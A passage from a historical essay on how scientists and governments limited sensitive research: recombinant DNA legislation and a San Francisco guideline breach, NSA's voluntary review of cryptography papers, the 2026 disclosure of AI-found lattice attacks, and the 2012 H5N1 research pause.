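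Twelve bills followed in the Congress of 1977 and 1978. Fredrickson's staff drafted a modest, temporary one that would have overridden local rules. Kennedy introduced the administration's bill in the Senate on 1 April 1977 and then rewrote it radically. His version would have created a national commission to license laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day for each violation, according to *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a hostile article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. Representative Paul Rogers sponsored the main rival bill in the House.

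| | Kennedy's bill | Rogers's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who would write the rules | A new national commission | The Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, whose department included NIH |
| Who would check laboratories | Federal inspectors, who could seize or destroy dangerous organisms | Mainly local committees, with a third of their members from outside the institution |
| Could a city be stricter? | Yes | Only with the secretary's permission |

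The item in the last row caused most of the trouble. At a National Academy of Sciences forum in March 1977, some academic scientists and drug companies that had fought legal controls supported a federal law. Park and Thacher attribute the change to what had happened in Cambridge, since a national law could protect laboratories from city councils.

To pursue this aim, Harvard and two other universities formed a group called Friends of DNA, which sent a monthly newsletter to about 75 universities and hired a lobbyist. When an amendment weakened the federal override in Rogers's bill, Harvard withdrew its support. A senior congressman, Harley Staggers, then asked a Harvard lobbyist to write a new bill. Congressional staff told Chira that the draft contained procedural errors, and Rogers produced another version that restored the strong override.

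Harvard had a reasonable argument for uniform rules. Without them, researchers would lose time to overlapping federal and local requirements and would have to choose a university partly by its city's regulations. But a strong federal override of local rules would have put at risk the precautions that the Cambridge board had just spent months working out. A White House official told Chira that "we'd hate to override the work of the community". Harvard was prepared to accept outside authority only from the department that already paid for much of its research.

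Other scientists opposed legislation more broadly. In June 1977, 137 participants at the Gordon Conference signed a letter to Congress against Kennedy's bill. Participants at the same annual meeting had asked for an investigation of the hazards four years earlier. Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology, led a spirited lobbying campaign. Philip Handler, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, warned that if regulation went too far "science could be shattered".

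The New York legislature did pass a restrictive bill. Norton Zinder, who had urged Berg's committee to call for a halt in 1974, was among the biologists who lobbied hard against it. Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it that summer as a restriction on academic freedom.

Zinder's two positions are compatible. The 1974 letter asked for a short pause in a few experiments, and the scientists could end it when they chose, whereas a statute might have lasted for decades. The worry that a law would be hard to change had some basis. Even the NIH guidelines, which Fredrickson could change without asking Congress, stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years because he had not included a procedure for revising them.

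The campaign was harsher inside universities. Junior faculty at Harvard risked their careers if they objected to senior colleagues' research, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977). Ursula Goodenough, an associate professor of biology, dropped out of the controversy, saying that "all of us were feeling very pressured". Congress was therefore hearing from a profession in which dissent could harm a career, and the 137 signatures may have overstated how much scientists agreed.

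In late September 1977 Kennedy withdrew support from his own bill, and The Harvard Crimson credited the scientists' campaign. The House bill and hopes of reviving the Senate bill survived into 1978, but Congress never passed either bill. Lobbying was one reason. McElheny also blames animosity between two House chairmen, and members disagreed about whether to trust scientists, local governments or neither.

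### An uncertified plasmid in San Francisco

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, made the discovery that Harvard had missed when they cloned the gene for rat insulin. It was the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned, and they broke the guidelines to do it.

*Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's paper for the US bioethics commission, gives the sequence of events. Two researchers in Boyer's laboratory had built a plasmid called pBR322, which was easier to use than earlier ones and, they thought, less likely to spread between bacteria. In mid-January 1977 the NIH advisory committee provisionally approved it. But under the guidelines, nobody could use a plasmid until the NIH director had also certified it, and the committee wanted more data before certification.

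News of the approval reached San Francisco by telephone. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months, apparently did not know that approval and certification were different, and he began cloning with the plasmid pBR322. A colleague, Peter Seeburg, used the same plasmid for the rat growth hormone gene. On 4 February members of the laboratory heard at a meeting that pBR322 was not certified. The work continued until at least 3 March.

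William Rutter, who ran the laboratory with Howard Goodman, then telephoned DeWitt Stetten, the deputy director of NIH. They agreed that the laboratory would destroy the bacteria and that nobody would make a formal report. Ullrich destroyed them on 19 March. After NIH certified another plasmid in April, he repeated the cloning with it. Rutter and Goodman announced their success at a press conference on 23 May and did not mention the first attempt.

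The university's biosafety committee learned of the breach from rumours. The head of NIH's recombinant DNA office learned of it on 9 September, when Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, phoned to ask about it. Wade published the story on 30 September, and a Senate subcommittee questioned the scientists in November.

The experiment endangered nobody. By May, tests had shown that pBR322, in weakened bacteria, was one of the safest systems available, and the plasmid Ullrich used for his legal second attempt was less safe. But the breach damaged the claim that scientists could be trusted to police themselves. An honest misunderstanding at the start would have done little harm if the laboratory had stopped on 4 February and reported what had happened.

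A trial judge took a much harsher view in 1995, when he decided a lawsuit the university had brought against the drug company Eli Lilly over the university's insulin patents. He found that the researchers had knowingly broken the guidelines after 4 February, had kept DNA from the forbidden experiments, and had published results from it as though they came from the permitted plasmid. He also concluded that Rutter had not been candid in telling the Senate that commercial interests played no part, and cited Goodman's notes of talks with Lilly and Genentech that March. Genentech had offered Goodman shares, equipment and consulting work. In a note of a call to the company on 15 March, Goodman wrote, "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet."

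Rutter and Goodman testified that they had destroyed all the cloned DNA, and the university appealed, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's decision in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (1997). The judge had also relied heavily on the expert evidence of Walter Gilbert, who had led Harvard's team in the insulin race. But the notes were Goodman's own, and they are hard to reconcile with what Rutter told the Senate.

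The timing of the news probably mattered more than the breach itself. Kennedy backed away from his bill in the last days of September, just before Wade's article appeared. Cook-Deegan thinks if the news had come out that spring, it might have wrecked Fredrickson's strategy and led to a stricter law. Rutter and Stetten's decision not to make a formal report may therefore have helped defeat the legislation, whether or not either of them intended this.

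Afterwards The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) quoted Everett Mendelsohn, a Harvard historian of science, who exaggerated when he said that preventing a similar breach at Harvard depended totally on scientists' self-regulation. NIH could still withhold money. It froze the recombinant DNA grants of Charles Thomas, a Harvard biologist who openly called the dangers imaginary, after an environmental group found that NIH had no signed agreement on file for him. Five months later it concluded that he had followed the safety rules and lifted the freeze. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician in Los Angeles, deliberately put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without permission. NIH ended several of his grants, and he resigned as head of his department.

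NIH could punish violators but was poor at finding them. An environmental group exposed the Thomas case, and journalists made the other two public. NIH's recombinant DNA office admitted that it was "desperately understaffed". The San Francisco investigations ended with no further action, even though the breach there was real and Thomas's was mostly paperwork.

### Why scientists thought they had overestimated the danger

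The advisory committee started rewriting the guidelines in January 1977, six months after NIH issued them. Fredrickson later admitted that the molecular biologists who wrote the first version had not taken enough advice from experts on infection. Those experts knew how unlikely it was that *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain, would become an epidemic germ.

Most of the reassurance concerned this one strain, K-12. To cause an epidemic, a bacterium has to settle in the gut, spread from person to person and make people ill. K-12 had lived in laboratories since the 1920s and did not normally settle in the human bowel. A foreign gene might make it produce something harmful, but would not by itself enable it to settle in the gut or spread between people. Researchers also showed that bacteria exchange genes in nature, which supported the argument that Bernard Davis had put to Berg in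 1974. Reason pointed out that by 1977 researchers had made billions of bacteria containing foreign genes without harming anyone.

The last of these arguments is weaker than it sounds, because a few years without an accident is good evidence against a germ that makes people ill within days but poor evidence against one that causes cancer twenty years later. The Cambridge board had wanted a national registry of laboratory workers for this reason, to track their long-term health.

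Scientists reviewed the evidence at a series of meetings. NIH held one on gut bacteria in August 1976. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, scientists combined old and new information about the bacteria and plasmids that researchers used. A joint American and European workshop in January 1978 covered the DNA of animal, plant and insect viruses. By then some of the most cautious scientists had changed their minds. Roy Curtiss, who had stopped his own plasmid experiments in 1974, wrote to Fredrickson in April 1977 to argue for looser rules.

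Loosening the guidelines still took two years. The committee's proposal came out in September 1977 and went through a two-day hearing that December. Specialists on viruses and plant diseases then met to reconsider some containment levels. The health department published a new draft in July 1978, held another hearing in September and received 170 letters. The revised guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979.

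The revised guidelines exempted many experiments and lowered the containment required for others. They also gave research institutions more responsibility for enforcement and included a procedure for further changes. In return, the department added more members of the public to the advisory committee. Fredrickson had feared that lay members would not follow the science, but he later decided they had helped to calm the dispute, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The department also asked the Food and Drug Administration and other regulators to use their existing powers to cover private laboratories, which partly closed the gap the bills had been meant to close. By the early 1980s NIH had removed nearly all the original controls.

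Critics suspected a political motive. Pamela Lippe, a lobbyist for Friends of the Earth, said NIH was softening the standards before Congress could write them into law. NIH replied that the proposals were older than the bill then before Congress. The committee had begun its revision before the first federal bill, but only by a month. Jonathan King, an MIT biologist, complained that NIH was "weakening the guidelines without any scientific criteria whatsoever". That was unfair to the Falmouth workshop, but his complaint that the agency had no proper programme for measuring the risks was better founded.

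### Patents and companies

The commercial stakes had begun to grow before Asilomar. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. The named inventors, Cohen and Boyer, had both signed the call for the pause, and Berg also knew about the application. Some Stanford biochemists objected, and the university replied that owning the patent would let it control how safely people used the technique. Yi sees little evidence that anyone controlled this effectively in the races that followed.

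By 1977, scientists who founded or advised companies had a second reason to dislike delay. A pause in 1974 had mainly meant losing time and credit, but now it could also mean losing shares and patents. The Harvard biologist George Wald said that some of the leading researchers sat on the boards of companies that wanted to use their work. Drug companies were also lobbying, and by November 1976 they were asking for changes to the federal rules.

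Susan Wright, a historian at the University of Michigan, has argued that pressures like these decided the outcome. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, Wright (2016) writes that "the exertion of social interests" settled the matter while the scientific uncertainties remained. She includes the interests of governments, drug companies and genetic engineering firms as well as those of scientists. Wright also took part in the controversy, raising the alarm in 1976 about her own university's plans for a recombinant DNA laboratory.

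Science for the People had made a similar argument during the dispute. In a statement printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), its Boston members, some of them scientists, said that how people interpreted the evidence about hazards depended on their interests and politics. They included themselves, writing that "we can hardly trust ourselves to be altruistic" about their own work. They wanted the research delayed until the public had some way to take part in the decision, and then limited to a few isolated laboratories. Park and Thacher added that a department that paid for the research should not also regulate it, and compared such a department to the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

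Politics also influenced how the group read the evidence. Its statement dismissed nearly all the promised benefits, including human insulin, which it considered unnecessary because insulin from pigs was adequate for most patients. Human insulin became the technology's first commercial health product. But the group's point about conflicts of interest did not depend on its view of insulin, and the San Francisco case confirmed that point within months.

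The scientists said the rules changed because the evidence had changed. Johnson, a scientist at Eli Lilly, wrote in *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983) that advice from experts on infection and containment, together with practical experience, had "led inevitably" to looser rules around the world. Lilly made the insulin, so he had an obvious interest in explaining the change this way.

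### Testing the two accounts

The order of events rules out the crudest version of each account. The August 1976 meeting on gut bacteria came before the first federal bill, so scientists did not invent the reassuring evidence to defeat Kennedy. But by then Cambridge had imposed its moratorium and Kennedy and Javits had written to the president, so the scientists never weighed the evidence without the threat of outside control.

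Some of the most important evidence already existed in 1975, when specialists knew a good deal about K-12. At Asilomar that year, Ephraim Anderson complained that hardly anyone in the room had handled dangerous germs. One thing that changed afterwards was whom the molecular biologists consulted. They had been slow to consult people who might have reassured them, and did so seriously only once the rules had become a burden, which self-interest explains well.

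It explains the conclusion less well. Infection specialists did not generally stand to gain from gene cloning, and the Cambridge board, which had even less to gain, let the work proceed before the Falmouth workshop met. If companies and ambitious scientists had controlled the process, they would hardly have accepted two years of hearings. Decades of experiments have since produced no evidence that the critics were right about K-12.

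Wright's argument is stronger about how confident people were at the time. NIH had planned an experiment, the Rowe-Martin study, to measure the risk directly. Opponents of the research sued to stop the study in May 1977, and a court did not refuse them an injunction until March 1978. The 137 scientists who told Congress in June 1977 that earlier warnings had been exaggerated were therefore relying on indirect evidence. That evidence was good for judging the risk of epidemics from one strain, but much less informative about slow diseases or other organisms.

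Wright's *Molecular Politics* compares Britain with the United States. Laboratory workers' unions had seats on the British advisory committee, and for about two years Britain did not follow the American path. After 1978 it relaxed its rules as well. British officials feared losing a new industry to other countries, but they were also reading the same research on K-12, so the comparison does not show whether competition or the research explains the change.

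Evidence and interests probably each explain a different part of the outcome. The findings about K-12 were a good reason to require fewer precautions, but not to exempt private companies from those that remained. The original purpose of the bills was to cover those companies. Opposition to rigid rules, city councils and unfamiliar regulators did far more to defeat the legislation than anything the scientists learned at Falmouth.

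Their fear of local rules proved largely mistaken, at least around Boston. The rules did drive some research away at first. Thomas Maniatis left Harvard to work at Cold Spring Harbor, and Biogen, a company founded in 1978, put its first major laboratory in Geneva. But by 1982 Biogen was negotiating with Cambridge over a pilot factory. During the negotiations, one of its technicians poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink, and the company's president sampled water from the sewers and answered questions from the city.

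Scheffler argues that episodes like this taught companies to value local regulation. A firm that had met a city's written requirements could show investors that a frightened council was unlikely to shut it down. By 2024 about ninety communities in Greater Boston had passed rules on recombinant DNA, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world.

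## Cryptography: researchers accept voluntary review by the agency that wanted control

Few cryptographers ever asked for limits on their own research. The pressure came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own. In the early 1980s, a study group made up mainly of academics recommended that researchers show NSA their papers before publication but remain free to ignore its advice. The group mostly wanted to avoid compulsory controls, because NSA's director had said he would seek legal power over publication unless somebody found a satisfactory alternative.

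According to *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1981), a set of secret lectures for new NSA staff, the agency had a near-monopoly on American knowledge of codes from the early 1950s until about 1970. By then companies were moving valuable data between computers and wanted to protect it. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography. Until then, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key. In a public-key system, each person publishes one key and keeps another private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's private key will decrypt it.

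A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT described a practical version called RSA. It works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is extremely hard. The researchers offered a copy of their report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people did (Corrigan-Gibbs 2014, in Stanford's magazine).

Boak explains that NSA was mainly afraid of helping the countries whose messages it could read. If first-class American mathematicians published work on codebreaking, those countries might learn from it and improve their codes. The mathematicians might also find a way to attack American systems, though this was less likely. Such a discovery could do damage for decades, because some of the government's code machines dated from soon after the Second World War and NSA was designing others to last until 2030.

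The historian David Kahn thought NSA exaggerated the first danger. His *Cryptology Goes Public* (1979) points out that Japan kept its main diplomatic cipher in 1941 despite an unequivocal report that the United States had broken it. In 1960 two NSA defectors named countries whose codes the agency could read, and several of those countries did not change them either. But more cautious governments replaced their codes on mere suspicion, and those were probably the ones NSA least wanted to alert.

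### A letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference at Cornell University. Meyer warned that the institute and its authors might be breaking arms export law. He gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA.

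His reading of the law had some basis. The export regulations listed cryptographic devices as munitions, alongside guns and warships, and also covered technical information about them. Disclosing that information to a foreigner counted as exporting it, even inside the United States. On paper, a professor who explained a new cipher at Cornell with a Canadian in the audience could have been exporting munitions without a licence.

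IEEE officials urged authors to clear their papers with the government, advice Kahn calls craven. MIT stopped mailing the RSA report while its lawyers looked into the matter. Hellman had already asked NSA which topics to avoid, but its staff would not tell him. He now consulted Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, who thought publication was legal. Schwartz added that if a court disagreed, Stanford could not pay Hellman's fine or go to jail for him.

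Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, had papers to give. Schwartz advised against letting them speak, because a long court case would be harder on a young researcher than on a professor with tenure. On 10 October the students stood on the stage while Hellman presented their work. Nobody prosecuted them, and MIT resumed its mailings. A Senate committee later found that Meyer had written the letter on his own initiative.

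NSA was officially behind the next incident. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep the device secret. If he disclosed its principles to anyone but federal agents, he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), the most detailed account of the dispute, reports that the office did not say why it had issued the order, how long it would last or whether Davida could appeal.

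Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a voice scrambler that they hoped to sell for about $100. After protests and heavy press coverage, the government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' order that October. NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, argued that Davida's academic freedom had never been at stake, because someone who applies for a patent is looking for profit. Kahn replies that Inman dodged the question of whether publishing the invention would have done harm. Bad publicity was a poor reason to release it if it was dangerous.

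NSA's legal position was also weaker than Meyer's letter suggested. In May 1978 the Justice Department told the president's science adviser that it was unconstitutional to use the export regulations to stop private researchers from disclosing their ideas. But the opinion was not binding, and the regulations did not change.

### Who should pay for cryptography?

The government provided most of the money for academic research on codes, much of it through the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that funds basic research. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) reports that in 1975 NSA claimed that it alone could legally fund such work. NSF's lawyers found no basis for this claim. In May 1977 NSF agreed to send NSA its cryptography proposals for comment, but refused to accept any unexplained recommendation against funding.

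NSA had already reviewed at least one important proposal by then, a funding application from Rivest. It approved the application, and he used the money to develop RSA. According to an internal NSA history, his wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". Rivest could hardly have described a discovery he had not yet made, which is a basic difficulty with judging research in advance.

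In July and August 1980 Inman wrote to NSF about new proposals from Adleman and Rivest. He said that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and he suggested that both men contact NSA about getting its support for the work. Adleman feared that NSA would then classify his research. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes a broader offer, in which NSA would have taken over all funding of unclassified cryptography and could have checked every proposal for secrets. Officials disagreed about how much this was a power struggle between the two agencies. The White House eventually decided that both would keep funding the field.

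NSF approved Adleman's grant in December 1980, but with a new condition. He had to tell NSF about any results that might need classification and delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected to the same wording in Rivest's grant as unnecessary, because it already sent NSA all its cryptography results when it sent them to other experts for comment. The two sides negotiated different wording, and Rivest received his grant in September 1981, more than a year after Inman's letter.

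Pierce mentions a scientist who turned down an NSF grant because he feared NSA would control his work. Boak, however, thought his agency had so far made little use of government funding, which he called a "wedge". He explained that the officials who awarded grants mostly came from universities and sympathised with academic freedom. He concluded that NSA would probably have to depend more on the good will of influential academics than on money or law.

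### The study group and its scheme

By 1979 Inman was saying publicly that open research on codes endangered national security. An internal NSA panel had given him a choice between doing nothing, seeking a new law and persuading researchers to cooperate voluntarily. He seems to have first sought a law modelled on the one that controls information about nuclear weapons. The internal history says his bill was "dead on arrival", because Congress wanted fewer military restrictions on trade and the Carter administration wanted to loosen the Pentagon's control.

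Inman then asked the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, to bring the two sides together. In 1980 the council created the Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF funding. Its nine members included university administrators, NSA's general counsel, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by their professional societies. Davida, whom NSA had tried to silence two years earlier, was also a member.

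The group first considered a compulsory system in which NSA would have defined which papers counted as cryptography and authors would have had to submit all of them for review before publication. NSA also outlined a law that would have made it a crime to publish certain work without a licence. The group rejected both. None of its members had sought a security clearance for the task, so they felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

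They adopted a much milder scheme, in which NSA would consult the professional societies about which subjects it wanted to see and then invite authors to send in their manuscripts. Authors would send a paper to NSA and to a journal at the same time. If NSA wanted cuts, it had to reply promptly and explain why, as far as it could without revealing secrets. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members appointed by NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or comply, so a paper could be published in full even if the committee sided with NSA.

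Davida was the only member to vote against it. In his minority report he argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied to real codes. He had already told Kahn that turning a theorem about the difficulty of mathematical problems into an encryption method was "trivial", so a reviewer trying to catch everything relevant would have to read a great deal of ordinary mathematics. He also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that NSA would cite the group's report as proof that the field needed government controls.

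These fears were reasonable in the early 1980s. The group's recommendations did not bind NSA, and Pierce reports that the agency threatened to enforce stricter laws if researchers didn't cooperate. In August 1982 federal departments used the export regulations to force the withdrawal of more than a hundred unclassified papers from an optical engineering conference in San Diego. But no compulsory review of cryptography papers followed, so Davida was too pessimistic on this point.

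The same episodes explain why the other academics accepted the scheme. They had seen that the government was willing to use secrecy orders and export law against researchers, and they gave up very little by agreeing to a prompt review that an author could ignore. They may have overestimated the threat of a new law, since Inman's bill had little support and the Justice Department had constitutional doubts, but the review was a small enough concession to be worth making even if a law was unlikely.

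Many cryptographers disliked even this much review, for principled reasons. In 1977 Hellman wrote to Schwartz that an increasingly computerised economy needed good commercial codes, and that the country's security was threatened from within without them. He was right, but he has since said that he did not reason very carefully at the time, and that in the heat of the dispute he decided to forget about what was right because he would never again have so much influence on society. Steven Aftergood, who studies government secrecy, told Corrigan-Gibbs that a researcher with a breakthrough naturally wants to publish it and so is "an interested party". Scientists who oppose limits can therefore be as self-interested as scientists who ask for them.

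### Forty-six papers

By 1982 authors had submitted about 46 papers under the new procedure. The NSA found national security problems in only two, and in each case the author and the agency reached an agreement that satisfied both.

Pierce nevertheless wrote two years later that the scheme had failed and that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it, a phrase he took from James Bamford's 1982 book on NSA. This is hard to reconcile with Wallerstein's figures. Cryptographers published fewer than 100 papers a year, so even if the scheme had been running for two years, 46 papers would have been about a quarter of the field's output. Pierce was also arguing for a law to replace voluntary review, so its failure suited his case. But MIT had already been sending its papers to NSA, so it might have sent some of the 46 without the scheme.

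NSA was not satisfied either. It worried about the precedent, and it disliked reviewing a paper at the same time as a journal did, because other people already had copies by then. It most feared that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, would slip through and do serious damage. It expected this to become more likely as companies drew more people into the field. Voluntary review was least useful against this kind of paper, since the author of a sensational result has the strongest reason to publish quickly. Hellman also observed that researchers who could not publish would "give 100 talks" instead.

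Wallerstein gave three reasons why the arrangement worked as well as it did. The field consisted of a few dozen people, most of whom knew and worked with one another, so a small staff could read everything they wrote. NSA used cryptography every day and could tell an important result from a harmless one. Problem papers were rare, so authors almost never had to choose between NSA's wishes and their own careers. He doubted that other sciences could copy the scheme, because few had all these advantages. NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines, the obvious contemporary model for controlling research, had to cover a far larger field.

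### How review faded while the argument grew

Nobody seems to have formally abolished the scheme. ACM (1994), a panel report from the Association for Computing Machinery, an American society of computer scientists, found that the two-year trial was still running after fourteen years. A few authors had decided not to publish at NSA's request, and others had made minor changes, but the panel saw no lasting harm to research. NSA had also helped behind the scenes to lift a secrecy order on a patent application that involved Shamir. The National Research Council repeated these findings in 1996, relying on the ACM report.

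Inman, however, told Corrigan-Gibbs that the process lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" because people had found so many new uses for cryptography. Both accounts may be partly right, since the procedure could have remained available to authors long after it stopped covering most of the important work.

Inman also said that the damage to national security had been smaller than he feared, because few people outside governments had wanted strong encryption. By the time Corrigan-Gibbs interviewed him, he was as worried about protecting private computers as Hellman had been in the 1970s. He said that if he had to make the decision again, he would want to know how quickly researchers could make good codes available.

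Meanwhile, NSA had found other ways to influence the field. Companies usually adopted the codes that the National Bureau of Standards approved, and in the 1970s NSA had persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key for the first of these, the Data Encryption Standard. NSA wanted 48 bits instead of 64, and the two compromised on 56. Removing a bit halves the number of possible keys, so anyone trying every key would have 1/256 as many to test as with 64 bits. In 1987 Congress gave the bureau, now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), responsibility for civilian computer security and left NSA to advise it.

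The next big fight was over encryption products. In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the police listen in with legal authorisation. NIST and the Treasury would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators could combine the halves to decrypt a call. The NSA had designed the system and kept its encryption method secret.

Almost all the written comments NIST received opposed the chip, but NIST approved the design as a voluntary standard in February 1994. Matthew Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, then found a way to use the chip while denying the police access. A few cryptographers did cooperate with the government, and some of them examined the secret encryption method at NIST's invitation and judged it strong. But most of the public argument was about who should be able to read private conversations, and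 a promise to let NSA review papers would not have settled that. Many of the chip's opponents were companies that sold encryption, so they were defending their business as well as their customers' privacy.

### The lattice results of 2026

In November 2026 an AI system made the discovery. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had used unreleased versions of them to study lattice cryptography, which protects secrets with hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST had based two of its newest standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, on lattices with a repeating structure. It intended both standards to resist quantum computers, which could one day break older codes such as RSA.

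Claude found a quantum attack in which the number of steps grows much more slowly than in earlier attacks as the lattice problems get larger. It isn't faster at the sizes used in current standards, which are far below the size at which it would become faster. For example, suppose one attack takes 2 to the power *n* steps and another takes *n* to the power 10. When *n* is 10, the first needs about a thousand steps and the second 10 billion. When *n* is 100, the second is about 10 billion times faster.

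Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, giving them 14 days to check the work before it was published on 30 November, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026). Anthropic then released the full papers and proofs, according to *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026). Three of the four papers strengthened confidence in lattices without the repeating structure.

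Anthropic had done something similar that summer, after finding an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system. It told HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies to government and industry partners. It notified NIST's public mailing list when it published the attack.

Even the short delay in November did some harm. On 28 November *The Guardian* reported that AI companies were withholding discoveries that might upend the security of the whole internet, and speculation spread online. The next day 21 cryptographers from universities and companies announced the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which offers advice on how to disclose a broken code. Several of them had been reading Anthropic's drafts since 16 November.

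The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared on the same day as the papers. The group calculated that a 302-digit number of quantum operations would still be far too few to break even the smallest versions of the two standards. It expected the attack to improve, but advised everyone to continue moving to the new codes, because quantum computers could break the old ones with far less effort. On 3 December NIST said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

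The group urged AI companies to share more of this research, including failed attacks and how hard the companies had tried, and did not ask them to keep it secret. Anthropic also gave up little by waiting two weeks, since the attack threatened no system in use. The government did see the work before the public did, which was something NSA had wanted in 1982.

AI companies were much more secretive about a second set of discoveries. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA and two other federal offices said several companies had told them of findings that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The officials saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that "protects the internet". *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026) notes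 that they did not say which systems were affected, only that NIST's new standards were not among them. Secrecy is easier to justify here than in the lattice case, because a published attack could expose people who still use the affected systems. But it also prevents outside researchers from checking how serious the weaknesses are.

By 7 December, government and industry were arguing over possible restrictions on AI research into encryption. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that large companies and independent experts insisted such controls would harm national security. Hellman had made a similar argument to Stanford's lawyer in 1977.

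## Gain-of-function research: a field divided over who may call for a halt

Influenza researchers came under pressure from other scientists, rather than from a government agency as cryptographers had. Most of these scientists did not do the experiments they wanted stopped. Two years earlier, the researchers who did them had called their own pause, on much less demanding terms.

The dispute began with H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, probably from birds, but it did not spread from person to person. In 2011 two teams altered it so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Centre in the Netherlands led one team, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin and the University of Tokyo led the other. NIH paid for both. Supporters of such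 work say that health officials learn from it which natural viruses to watch for and that vaccine makers get a head start.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal panel, read the drafts before publication. It first recommended that the journals remove details that someone could misuse, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025). In March 2012 it reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish one paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the other. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* reports that Francis Collins, the director of NIH, and Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that had funded the experiments, argued for publication at a meeting with the board. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, found the public health argument compelling but went home exhausted,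 wondering "what if something bad does happen?"

### Sixty days that became a year

On 20 January 2012, while the two papers were still in dispute, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced in *Science* and *Nature* that they would pause some of their research for 60 days. They would do no research that led to H5N1 viruses better able to spread among mammals, and no experiments with live viruses that had already spread between ferrets. The news service of CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, pointed out in *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) that they did not offer to hold back the papers.

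Paul Berg and his colleagues had called for a halt in 1974 because nobody knew how dangerous their experiments were. The flu researchers were much more confident. They attributed the public alarm to a "perceived fear" of an accident, and assured readers that highly trained people had done the work in secure laboratories. They wanted time to explain the benefits and for governments to decide what to do. Fouchier called it "a pity that it has come to this" and acknowledged that he and the other organisers had worried about a government move to stop such research, which the pause was meant to forestall. Even so, the organisers took the recombinant DNA moratorium as one of their models.

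The signatories gave something up, because the pause stopped their own follow-up experiments. But the two teams had already finished the work that made them famous, and both papers came out that spring. And because so many leading flu researchers had signed, anyone else was unlikely to overtake them during the pause.

Fauci told *Nature* that researchers had been concerned about an open-ended moratorium, and that 60 days was a reasonable start. Michael Osterholm, who directed CIDRAP and sat on the biosecurity board, welcomed the pause but doubted that anyone could agree on an international plan in 60 days. No one did, and the signatories extended the pause. That October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that some countries had put proper safety conditions in place and others nearly had, so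 researchers with approval from their own governments and institutions should resume work. In January 2013 the 39 original signatories and one new one declared the pause over.

The same people had begun the pause, set its terms and ended it, but the rules for funding their work changed. NIH had shown flu researchers a draft of new rules in December 2012, and it issued them the following February. Officials in the health department, which oversees NIH, would now review any proposal likely to produce an H5N1 virus that spread through the air between mammals. A proposal had to meet seven conditions, including good safety precautions and the lack of any less risky way to answer the same question.

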